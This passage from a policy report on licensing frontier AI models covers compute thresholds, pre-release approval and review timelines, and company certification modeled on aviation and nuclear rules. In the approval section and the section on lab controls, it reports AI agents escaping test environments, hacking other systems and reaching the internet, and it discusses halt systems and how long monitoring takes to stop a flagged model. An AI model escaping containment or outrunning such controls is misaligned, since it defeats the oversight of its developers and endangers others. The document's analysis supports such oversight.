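| FRONTIER Act, July 2026, frontier developers | Over 10²⁶ | None | Transparency and incident reports | Under Secretary can only raise it |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026, large developers | Over 10²⁶ | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Also a framework, an annual audit and registration | Under Secretary can only raise it |
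| FRONTIER Act, July 2026, very large developers | Over 10²⁶ | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Also assessment by a licensed verification organization | Under Secretary can only raise it |

SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), has two classes of developer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, and that a revenue test defines a separate class of large frontier developers. All frontier developers must publish transparency reports, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). A startup that trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore have duties under SB 53 even if it had no revenue. Summaries often get this wrong. CSIS, for example, describes the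 law as covering only developers with at least $500 million in revenue.

The dollar thresholds have changed considerably in negotiation. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) recorded that SB 53's revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns. Roll Call (2026) reported that the Great American AI Act in Congress also defined large developers as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The FRONTIER Act then set a revenue threshold of $50 million over three years, but added the $1 billion spending test. These figures are estimates of which companies can afford the paperwork and are not based on evidence about danger.

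A few bills have used the cost of computation to decide which models are covered. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models above 10²⁶ FLOP only if the computation cost more than $100 million. According to CSIS, Michigan's H.B. 4668 covers a model that cost over $5 million in compute if its developer spent over $100 million on compute in the previous year. The Michigan bill has no FLOP threshold.

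### Working out a model's compute

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of training data can estimate its compute. The size is the number of weights, also called parameters. Developers count data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

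training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The 400-billion-parameter model is well above the EU's threshold and well below California's. It would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The model resembles Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, which has 405 billion parameters. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

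Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model on which DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives an estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's upper threshold.

The choice of threshold greatly affects how many models a law covers. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The real numbers are probably higher, because developers publish little about their newest models and Epoch must estimate from public information.

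A well-funded startup can already afford to cross the lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. At a rental price of $2 an hour, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million and 10²⁶ about $140 million. These prices cover only the final training run, not staff, data or failed experiments.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, raised a similar objection in October to the bill that Anthropic had been circulating. He said its threshold of 10²⁵ would eventually cover much smaller AI startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The criticism is fair for a threshold of 10²⁵ alone, but it applies poorly to Anthropic's June framework, which excludes small companies by also requiring $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in research and development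 spending.

### How well compute tracks danger

The abilities a developer can get from 10²⁵ FLOP change every year, whereas an airplane of a given weight and speed carries as much energy today as it did in 1950. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years, and a developer could then reach it without crossing California's threshold.

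Meanwhile, falling prices let more companies cross any fixed threshold with models that are no longer remarkable. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that an overly broad definition will impose unnecessary regulation on relatively benign models. A fixed threshold can therefore be both too broad and too narrow, and raising or lowering it reduces one problem but worsens the other.

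In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the most thorough case against compute thresholds. They accept that laws routinely use proxies, but argue that this one relied on the assumption that training compute would be the main source of a model's abilities. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons before it answers and does better on many tasks when given more time to reason. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, although it was very probably below SB 1047's threshold.

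Running a model can take a very large amount of computation. Our 400-billion-parameter model performs about 800 billion operations per token, so 100,000 tokens of reasoning take 200 times as much computation as a 500-token answer. None of this counts toward its training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that a developer can run hundreds of small models together, and they ask why anyone should think such a system is safer than one large model.

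Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, creates another gap because the small model gains much of the large one's ability with much less compute. An early version of New York's RAISE Act had a separate threshold for distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute. CSIS thinks legislators probably added it in response to DeepSeek, and that they dropped it because developers might find other ways to make small models powerful. That is a good reason not to name a technique in a statute, but the final Act leaves the gap open by relying on a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and a revenue test.

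Some small models could also be dangerous because they are specialized. Newsom gave this as a reason for vetoing SB 1047, warning that laws aimed at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set a general reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP but a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

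It can also be unclear which compute to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the compute it used to generate artificial training data or to repeat part of a failed run. Suppose a lab spends 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on training and 3 × 10²⁵ on having an older model write the training data. The total is above 10²⁶, but the July text of the FRONTIER Act mentions only training and later modifications, so the lab could argue that its model is not covered. S. 2938 defines "computing power" to include what a developer uses to train and run models, which gives the government a better argument for counting the compute spent on generating data.

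The FRONTIER Act does not state whether the original training and the fine-tuning it counts must be done by the same company, so a hospital that spent $5,000 fine-tuning a published frontier model might become a frontier developer. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute, though this threshold is indicative. An American bill should include a similar rule.

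### The case for keeping compute

The main advantage of using compute is that it can be estimated before training starts, when no test of ability is possible. A developer has to decide in advance how many chips to reserve and for how long, so it knows roughly how much compute the model will take. The FRONTIER Act and S. 2938 can both cover a developer that has only started to train a model, because the plan already shows that the model will cross the threshold.

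Compute is also fairly easy to check. Training at 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy 100,000 H100s for about a month, and an inspector could compare a developer's figure with its chip purchases, electricity bills or cloud contracts. Once the law specified what to count, two honest inspectors would get similar answers, whereas they might disagree widely about whether a model was "capable of assisting a cyberattack".

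Compute is still not a good measure of danger. Epoch estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, its less capable predecessor, so ranking by compute can put even two models from the same company in the wrong order. Compute is more useful for choosing which models to examine closely, much as a tax office uses income to decide which returns to audit without assuming that high earners cheat.

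### Capability and company size as alternatives

Lawmakers could also use a capability threshold to decide which models the law covers. Capability is closest to what they care about, and the threshold would cover a small distilled model as readily as a large one. Anthropic, which uses a compute threshold for now, accepts that a capability threshold may make sense as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

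Ball and Ramakrishnan give two good reasons not to rely on capability alone. Dangerous abilities are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. And if the law covers a company only once it finds a dangerous ability, the company has a reason not to look. The second problem is much smaller if another rule already requires testing. Regulators can use a compute threshold to determine which models need testing, then use the results to determine what further duties apply.

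They would instead define coverage mainly by the company. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Legislators can follow company budgets more easily than training methods, and the budgets change more slowly. A large lab would also remain covered when it released a small but powerful model. However, the clause could miss a company with 40 employees and a stolen or distilled model, because it might never spend $1 billion.

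Whether a law measures revenue or spending also matters. Suppose that a lab raises $8 billion, trains the most capable model in the world, uses it only internally and sells nothing. SB 53 and the July FRONTIER Act would put the lab in the lowest class because it has no revenue. The FRONTIER Act would not even require it to publish a transparency report, since that duty begins when a developer deploys a model to others. Anthropic's framework would cover the lab fully because either revenue or spending is enough to qualify, which makes its test the better one for a law concerned with internal use.

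### Tiers by danger and tiers by size

S. 2938 has a single threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. It puts systems above that level into the testing program and imposes no requirements on those just below it. Anthropic's framework also has a single class of covered developer, but those developers must do more for some models than for others.

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into tiers by size, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The Office of Rep. Trahan explains that each tier adds to the duties of the one below. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before they may develop or run a frontier model, which amounts to registration.

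These tiers, though, are based on the company's size rather than the danger of its model. In aviation, by contrast, an airline with one Boeing 737 must follow Part 121 just as United Airlines does, because a crash would be just as deadly for its passengers. Under the FRONTIER Act, two companies with equally dangerous models could have very different duties because one had more revenue. There is a practical case for sparing small companies, but a drafter should recognize that doing so is a concession on cost.

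The EU comes closer to tiers based on danger. The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk, using criteria that include benchmark results and the number of users. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model poses no such risk. The number of users is reasonably comparable to the number of seats on an airliner, since a fault in a widely used model can affect many people at once. CSIS suggests that Michigan could adopt a similar power to designate models in place of its low threshold based on cost.

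American lawmakers have been reluctant to give regulators this freedom. California's legislature cut a provision from SB 53 that would have let the attorney general adjust its definition of a developer. S. 2938 would let the Energy Secretary propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to take account of more efficient training, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but allows only increases. If a much cheaper way to train dangerous models appeared, the Under Secretary would have to wait for Congress to lower the threshold.

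A better law would let the regulator raise or lower the threshold after giving public notice and reasons that a court could review. It would also let the regulator add a capability test without new legislation. The law could require developers to register and test models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and to get approval for models that show a listed dangerous ability, whatever the company's size. The regulator should be able to designate smaller models as well. Two or three broad tiers would be enough to start with, because the tests are still too immature to support finer ones.

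## Approving a model before release, and how long it takes

A developer subject to a licensing law needs to know what to file, when to file it and how long the decision will take. *Certified Safe* covers the first two in detail. It describes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration inside the Department of Energy, with a procedure adapted from the FAA's type certification. A board of independent machine-learning experts and senior agency staff would oversee each large project and could reject the developer's material at any gate, a point the project cannot pass without the agency's agreement.

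### From the first filing to the last inspection

| Stage | What the developer files | Who decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The training compute it expects to use | The agency | Above 10²⁶ FLOP, the project enters the process |
| Before training | The model's design and data, a training timeline, predicted abilities, safety measures, and the security of each data center | The board | Authorization to train |
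| During training | Test results at checkpoints, and a plan for the final tests | The board, using requirements that the agency writes with the developer | Final testing can begin, or training must pause |
| Before deployment | The final test results and the arguments that rest on them | The board | A deployment card and instructions for continued safety |
| After deployment | Incident reports, notice of further safety training, and new capability tests | The agency | The certificate continues, or the agency fines the developer, suspends the certificate or revokes it |

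The application to train involves the most guesswork, because there is no model to examine yet. The agency sets security and safety measures to match the abilities the developer predicts for each checkpoint, a saved intermediate version of the model. The developer pays for unnecessary safeguards if it overestimates those abilities, and risks a halt if it underestimates them. If a model matched the best in the world a third of the way through training and seemed likely to improve much further, the board could stop the run.

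Training a frontier model takes several months, and under the plan, the agency and the developer prepare the certification documents during that time. The agency takes the lead in drafting the certification basis, which lists the requirements for that particular model. The developer drafts a test plan to show that the model meets each requirement. The FAA similarly saves time by planning its tests while the manufacturer builds prototypes.

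After training, the developer runs the tests. The agency has full access to the model and checks the results by repeating a sample of the tests, without announcing which ones. It can also add tests of its own. If the model misses a requirement, the developer can offer more evidence, change the model or ask to deploy it under narrower conditions. Changing the model means repeating a large share of the tests, so developers may well prefer the narrower conditions.

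The certificate needs no regular renewal, but the developer and the agency periodically retest the model with the newest methods for drawing out its abilities. A developer that wants to train the model further to fix a safety problem notifies the agency, and the model generally stays in service while some of the tests are run again. This is sensible, because developers would be less willing to fix safety problems if every fix took the model offline.

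### Why release may be too late

Before a model is released, thieves may copy its weights or its developer may start using it. To guard against theft, *Certified Safe* proposes that the agency approve data centers before training starts and rate them by the strength of the attackers they could keep out.

Stix and colleagues expect labs to have strong reasons to use new models internally, because AI researchers are their scarcest and most valuable staff. A lab that automates these researchers' work can pull further ahead of its rivals.

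There is now some evidence of how much this matters. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic in October 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main finding was that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI doing research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Outsiders cannot easily check it because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A licensing agency could require a developer to hand over such evidence and still keep it from competitors.

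Models have also caused trouble during testing. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). A law that applied only at release would not have covered a model still in testing.

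Aviation and nuclear power both require permission before trials. Stix and colleagues include experimental aircraft and reactor research in their review of how other industries handle unfinished products. A prototype airliner needs an experimental airworthiness certificate before its first flight. The manufacturer tells the FAA the purpose of the flights, their estimated number or duration, and where they will take place. Test pilots must stay over open water or sparsely populated land with light air traffic, and they may not carry paying passengers. At this stage the FAA limits how many people a dangerous design could hurt, but does not yet require proof that the design is safe.

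The NRC requires much more for a test reactor. Like a power plant, it needs a construction permit and then an operating license, even if it will never sell electricity. Kairos Power applied in September 2021 to build Hermes, a test reactor in Tennessee, and received its construction permit in December 2023. A 2025 executive order opened another route by having the Department of Energy authorize some test reactors itself. The NRC requires more because a reactor accident can harm people miles away, whereas a prototype aircraft can be kept away from towns.

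The experimental certificate is the better pattern for most AI testing. A developer would tell the agency which staff and programs could use the new model, what networks it could reach, who would watch it and how they would shut it down. The agency could answer within days, because it would be judging only the test environment, not yet the model. For a model that could cause a catastrophe if it escaped, the fuller review used for reactors makes more sense.

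Either permit would be hard to enforce because a model running on a company's own servers looks much like any other program, whereas people can see an unlicensed aircraft in flight. *Certified Safe* ranks secret internal deployment among the hardest problems for its scheme. A company could copy a model right after an agency-supervised training run and let its engineers use the copy. The paper's main suggested defense is legal protection for employees who report the violation, which would help only if someone inside the company noticed and objected.

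### Which bills reach inside the lab

The SAFE AI Act draft goes furthest of the bills in Congress because it would have the government test models before internal deployment. The July FRONTIER Act and S. 2938 leave the decision on internal use to the developer, and the MONITOR Act, as reporters have described it, requires approval only before release. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it gives the state no power to stop that use.

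Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed AI laws and found that, in most cases, "deploy" could be read more broadly than public or commercial release. Some definitions explicitly include internal use. Courts may not read the others that broadly, so a law meant to cover a lab's own use of its models should say so in its definition. The definition should also separate ordinary use by staff from supervised tests. Otherwise, developers will need approval before they can test whether a model is safe enough to be approved.

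### Years for aircraft and reactors, weeks for models

Boeing applied in January 2012 to amend an existing type certificate to cover the 737 MAX, and the FAA approved the amendment in March 2017, just over five years later. NuScale Power submitted its small reactor design to the NRC at the end of 2016, and the NRC certified it in January 2023, about six years later.

Both companies spent only part of that time waiting for officials. Boeing applied while it was still designing the aircraft and first flew one in January 2016. NRC staff finished their technical review of NuScale's design in August 2020, and the agency spent most of the remaining time turning the approval into a regulation. An AI law should avoid that last step, because a model could be obsolete before the agency had finished answering the public comments on it.

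Some AI developers now release new models less than three months apart. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025, and Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, 73 days later. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025, and GPT-5.4 on March 5, 2026, 84 days later. In 2024, *Certified Safe* could still assume a new generation of models every year or two. Some of these releases are modest updates, but a licensing law would still require some kind of review for them.

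The review periods proposed for AI are short. A bill that opponents blocked in the Senate in September 2026 would have provided 45 days of access to a model. Under Dario Amodei's plan of November 2026, developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one.

Whether 90 days is long depends on how fast the technology moves. METR measures progress by time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Over a period of *t* months, task length therefore grows by a factor of:

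growth = 2^(*t* ÷ 3.6)

Ninety days is 2.96 months, which gives 2^0.82, or about 1.8.

| Period | Length | Growth in task length at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own waiting period | 14 days | 1.1 times |
| Access under the blocked Senate bill | 45 days | 1.3 times |
| Amodei's proposed wait | 60 to 90 days | 1.5 to 1.8 times |
| Boeing 737 MAX, application to approval | 5 years, 1 month | More than 100,000 times |
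| NuScale design, application to certification | 6 years | About a million times |

No one knows whether the trend will last another year, so the last two rows are useless as forecasts, but they rule out copying the FAA's or the NRC's review times. The 90-day figure is more believable. The best public models METR tested reached about 27 hours on its newer, harder tasks, so if the trend held, the best models would reach about 48 hours by the end of a 90-day review.

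A test showing that a model can help make a pathogen would still be correct after three months of review, because the model would not change. But some judgments depend on comparison with other models. An agency might approve a model because it adds little to what people can already get, or hold it back because it adds a lot, and other models released during those three months could reverse either conclusion. Safeguards also become less reliable over time, since attackers can use newer models to look for ways around them.

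Reviews also pile up if each takes longer than the gap between releases. Suppose that one team reviews a developer's models one at a time, takes 90 days over each and receives a new one every 73 days. Each model then waits 17 days longer than the one before it, so the sixth waits 85 days for its review to start. A second team would clear the backlog. The developer might instead release models less often, with more changes in each. That would suit the agency's schedule, but its staff would have to assess a bigger change in each review.

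### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law that reaches further into the lab than his June proposals did. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes its five parts:

- Developers would assess risks whenever they started to train a frontier model or to use one internally, as well as at release.
- The government or licensed third parties would test models, with power to block both releases and internal training.
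- Outside evaluators would work inside the labs with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors do in banks.
- A developer would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Models that crossed set levels of capability could not go through training or deployment without matching gains in safety and security.

Amodei proposes the wait to slow recursive self-improvement. He considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models, shorter than the 60 to 90 days he proposes, during which staff can still use the new model for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) describes the shorter wait as a sign of the pressure on labs to keep up with rivals and satisfy investors. Anthropic has also postponed pre-training of its next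 model from November to at least January, and it has paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

Critics think the wait would achieve little. Gould and Bostock tested the proposal with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). In their results, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect was small because researchers could keep working with the previous AI model, which was only slightly behind. Both delays fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei had earlier argued could greatly reduce the risk. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström, who wants development to stop altogether, finds the 14-day wait almost too inadequate to discuss.

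The forecast depends on a speculative model of how AI progress will unfold, but the point about the previous model is sound. The wait does little to slow AI progress. It could be more useful as a review period, but currently nobody has to approve anything when it ends. An agency could test the new model during those 60 to 90 days and then decide whether the developer may use it for research. This would make the wait part of licensing without lengthening it.

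### Ways to shorten the wait

The simplest way to save time is rolling review, in which the agency examines evidence as it arrives. The European Medicines Agency began reviewing data on the Pfizer–BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine in October 2020, received the formal application on December 1 and recommended approval on December 21. *Certified Safe* proposes that developers submit evidence for each requirement as soon as it is ready, with a final period for reviewing all the evidence together. The final period matters because two safeguards can each pass their own tests and still fail together. The drawback of rolling review is that early results may come from a checkpoint that differs from the finished model, so the agency would have to repeat the important tests.

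A regulator can also approve a family of similar products. Kairos applied in July 2023 to build Hermes 2, a plant with two reactors based on the first Hermes design. It got the construction permit in 16 months, while the original took more than two years. For AI, the agency could examine a developer's hosting, monitoring and filters once, then test only what was different about each new model. The approval should set a ceiling on measured abilities, so that a much more capable model could not qualify under it. Family approval does not guarantee speed, as the 737 MAX showed, and it tempts companies to present a new design as an old one.

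Under default approval, a product becomes legal if the agency misses its deadline. The 1938 US drug law worked this way, allowing a company to start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA stopped it. In September 1960, a company applied to sell thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence was poor and repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the clock each time. By late 1961, doctors in Europe had linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962, Congress gave the FDA 180 days to review applications and barred companies from selling a drug until the agency had actually approved it.

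Default approval would therefore repeat an old mistake. A developer could release its model without the agency's approval unless the agency blocked it by the deadline, which favors developers that submit huge files to an overworked agency. A conscientious reviewer can gain time by finding fault with the paperwork, as Kelsey did, but a law should not depend on that.

A law can set a deadline for the agency's decision without approving the model automatically if the agency misses it. President Trump's 2025 order on the NRC called for final decisions on new reactors within 18 months, enforced by caps on the agency's fees. An AI law could give the agency 60 days to decide and allow one extension with written reasons. After that, the developer could ask a court to order a decision, but the court would not choose the outcome. This seems a fair way to divide the risk, provided that Congress pays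 for enough staff to meet the deadline.

An emergency recall lets the agency correct a mistaken approval. On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737-9 MAX in flight, and the FAA grounded 171 of the aircraft the next day. *Certified Safe* suggests that a recall power may matter even more for AI, because drug companies usually recall dangerous products themselves to protect their reputations, while an AI developer might profit from keeping an unsafe model in service.

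Anthropic's draft bill would let the government use emergency powers to block a release if the model imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The numbers are reasonable, but the word "imminently" could prevent the government from blocking some dangerous models. A model that made it much easier to build a biological weapon might harm nobody for a year while somebody did the laboratory work. A lower threshold for a short suspension would be safer if the company could contest it promptly. The Senate draft that Stan described would let companies challenge a block in federal court.

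An agency could approve a hosted model fairly quickly, because the developer can switch it off if the approval turns out to be wrong. The agency should take longer over an open release, because people may have copied the weights thousands of times by the end of the first day, and no one can recall those copies.

### China's filing system and the EU's market powers

China already clears generative AI services before they reach the public. Under interim rules that took effect on August 15, 2023, the provider of a service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice the filing works as a license, because officials test the service and the provider waits for clearance. On paper it resembles registration, and the filing procedure that the rules refer to gives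 providers ten working days after launch to file.

Baidu and several other companies opened their chatbots to the general public on August 31, 2023, 16 days after the rules took effect. By the end of 2024, the administration had cleared 302 services. A company that builds its product on a cleared model usually only has to register it with the provincial authorities, which is a form of family approval.

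These numbers show that an AI industry can keep releasing products when they need approval before launch, but officials might not be able to check for catastrophic dangers as quickly. The Chinese tests are largely about content, including political content, and a provider can prepare for them with a bank of a few thousand questions. Finding out whether a model could help with a cyberattack or hide its abilities takes much more work. The rules also exempt research and internal use that does not serve the public, so a Chinese lab can run an unapproved model on its own servers indefinitely.

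The European Union relies on powers that apply after release. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross 10²⁵ FLOP, but it needs no approval to put the model on the market. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and ask providers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. It can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A careful developer therefore doesn't have to wait to release a model, but the public is exposed to any harm the model causes while the Commission gathers evidence.

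Incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments may show how far the Commission's powers extend. On December 4, 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers these incidents. If they are right, the Commission could not stop a developer from testing a model carelessly before release, though it could have a model already on the market withdrawn from sale in all 27 member countries.

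## Certifying the company that builds the model

A licensing agency can examine the company as well as its models. It can check who runs the company, how the company trains and tests its models, and whether anyone can stop a training run that goes wrong. The FAA examines airlines this way, and the NRC examines the companies that build and operate reactors.

### What an airline has to show

A new airline must convince the FAA that it can provide service "with the highest possible degree of safety in the public interest". According to the FAA's *Introduction to Certification*, the process has five phases and three gates. The two most important phases are the design assessment and the performance assessment. In the first, inspectors judge whether the airline's programs and procedures would meet the regulations if everyone followed them. In the second, they watch the staff at work.

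*Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 121 of this chapter*, in the eCFR, requires the airline to have five kinds of full-time manager: a director of safety, a director of operations, a chief pilot for each category of aircraft, a director of maintenance and a chief inspector. A small or unusual airline can get approval for a different set. The managers, and anyone else who controls operations, must have suitable training and experience and understand the airline's manual, which sets out each manager's duties and authority. The airline must tell the FAA within 10 days if a manager leaves.

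Before any test flights, the airline works through hypothetical problems with FAA staff in tabletop exercises, as the FAA's *Completing the Certification Process* explains. It also submits plans for demonstrating an emergency evacuation and a ditching. Then it flies the aircraft without paying passengers. The aircraft already has its type certificate, so these flights mainly test the company. The eCFR's *Aircraft proving tests* normally requires at least 50 hours of them for each type of airplane and each kind of operation. A type new to airline service needs at least 100 hours, including 10 at night that the FAA cannot waive. A change that materially affects how the aircraft flies normally requires another 50 hours.

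Airlines must also run a safety management system, a company-wide method for finding hazards and checking that the precautions against them work. Under the eCFR's *Safety Management Systems*, an airline must analyze the hazards whenever it introduces or changes a system, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before it uses a new precaution. It must also give employees a confidential way to report problems without fear of reprisal. One accountable executive has final authority over operations, controls the money and staff, and signs the safety policy, so the airline cannot give the responsibility to a safety officer who has no budget.

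The requirement applied only to scheduled and other large airlines until 2024, when the FAA extended it to charter companies and to most firms that both design and build aircraft. Existing manufacturers have until May 28, 2027, to put their systems into effect. A company that holds both the type certificate and the production certificate for a product must also send the FAA a summary of its confidential employee reports every six months.

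### The 18 nuclear criteria

A nuclear license applicant must describe its quality assurance program, the system of controls it applies to safety-related work. Appendix B to Part 50, in the eCFR, sets 18 criteria for these programs. The NRC's predecessor adopted them in 1970, and they fall into seven groups:

- Organization: who is responsible (criterion I) and what the program covers (II).
- Design and documents: design control (III), written procedures (V) and document control (VI).
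- Purchasing: purchase documents (IV) and checks on what suppliers deliver (VII).
- Materials and work: tracing parts (VIII), special processes such as welding (IX), and handling, storage and shipping (XIII).
- Inspection and testing: inspection (X), test control (XI), measuring equipment (XII), and labels that show whether an item has passed (XIV).
- Faults: keeping defective items out of use (XV) and corrective action (XVI).
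- Proof: records (XVII) and audits (XVIII).

Criterion I requires the people who check the work to report to managers senior enough to give them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule" when either conflicts with safety. The checkers may work for the same company as the people they check. The company can hire contractors to run the program but remains responsible for it.

Design control means that somebody other than the original designer checks each design by reviewing it, repeating the calculations in another way or testing a prototype under the worst conditions it should withstand. Design changes go through controls as strict as those for the original. The Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California showed why these checks matter. In September 1981, days after receiving a license for low-power operation, the plant's owner found that engineers had used a diagram of the wrong reactor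 to work out earthquake loads on some equipment. The NRC suspended the license that November.

For test control, the company writes down the procedure and acceptable limits before a test, then confirms that the instruments and conditions are right. Setting the limits first makes it harder to excuse a bad result afterward. Corrective action requires the company to find the cause of any significant fault, prevent it from recurring, and report the cause and the fix to management. Auditors check whether the whole program works, and they may not audit an area for which they are directly responsible.

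Under Criterion X, if inspecting a finished product is impossible or impractical, the company must monitor the methods, equipment and people that produce it. If neither inspection nor monitoring is adequate alone, the company must do both. An AI lab would nearly always need to do both, because nobody can inspect the weights of a frontier model and list everything the model will do.

### What a lab already has

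OpenAI has built some of these controls, partly in response to its own failures. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, reports that an earlier alert there did not lead to the expected shutdown. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes separate controls for research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Training takes place without internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

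OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a halt system connected to every job in which the company's researchers run a model, including jobs that generate training material. The system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if Control Room fails. Many reactors have a similar feature, in which electromagnets hold up the control rods so that a power failure drops them into the core.

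The 35 seconds start only when somebody decides to act. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI halts a flagged process if its staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If they used the full 30 minutes, the model could keep running for more than half an hour after the alert. An agent can do a lot in that time, so a regulator should measure the time from the first alert to the stop.

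OpenAI has also started to use safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new abilities emerge as models improve. This is a reasonable position for a lab, but a license applicant could not use it to excuse a weak case.

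The independence of OpenAI's safety staff is harder to judge. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, which senior leadership can approve or reject. A board committee oversees these decisions. Criterion I would allow executives to make the final decision, but an inspector would want to know whether the advisers' jobs or bonuses depended on the launch date.

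Other labs have parts of such a system. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that nine companies' policies include capability thresholds and eleven cover security for model weights. A written promise is weaker evidence than a working control, which is why the FAA assesses performance as well as design.

The table compares the older requirements with their equivalents at a lab. "No common standard" means that individual labs may do the work, but the industry has not agreed on what counts as doing it properly.

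| Older requirement | Equivalent at a lab | Present state |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable executive and named managers (airlines) | An executive who controls research budgets; heads of training, evaluation and security | Labs have such executives, but no agency checks their qualifications |
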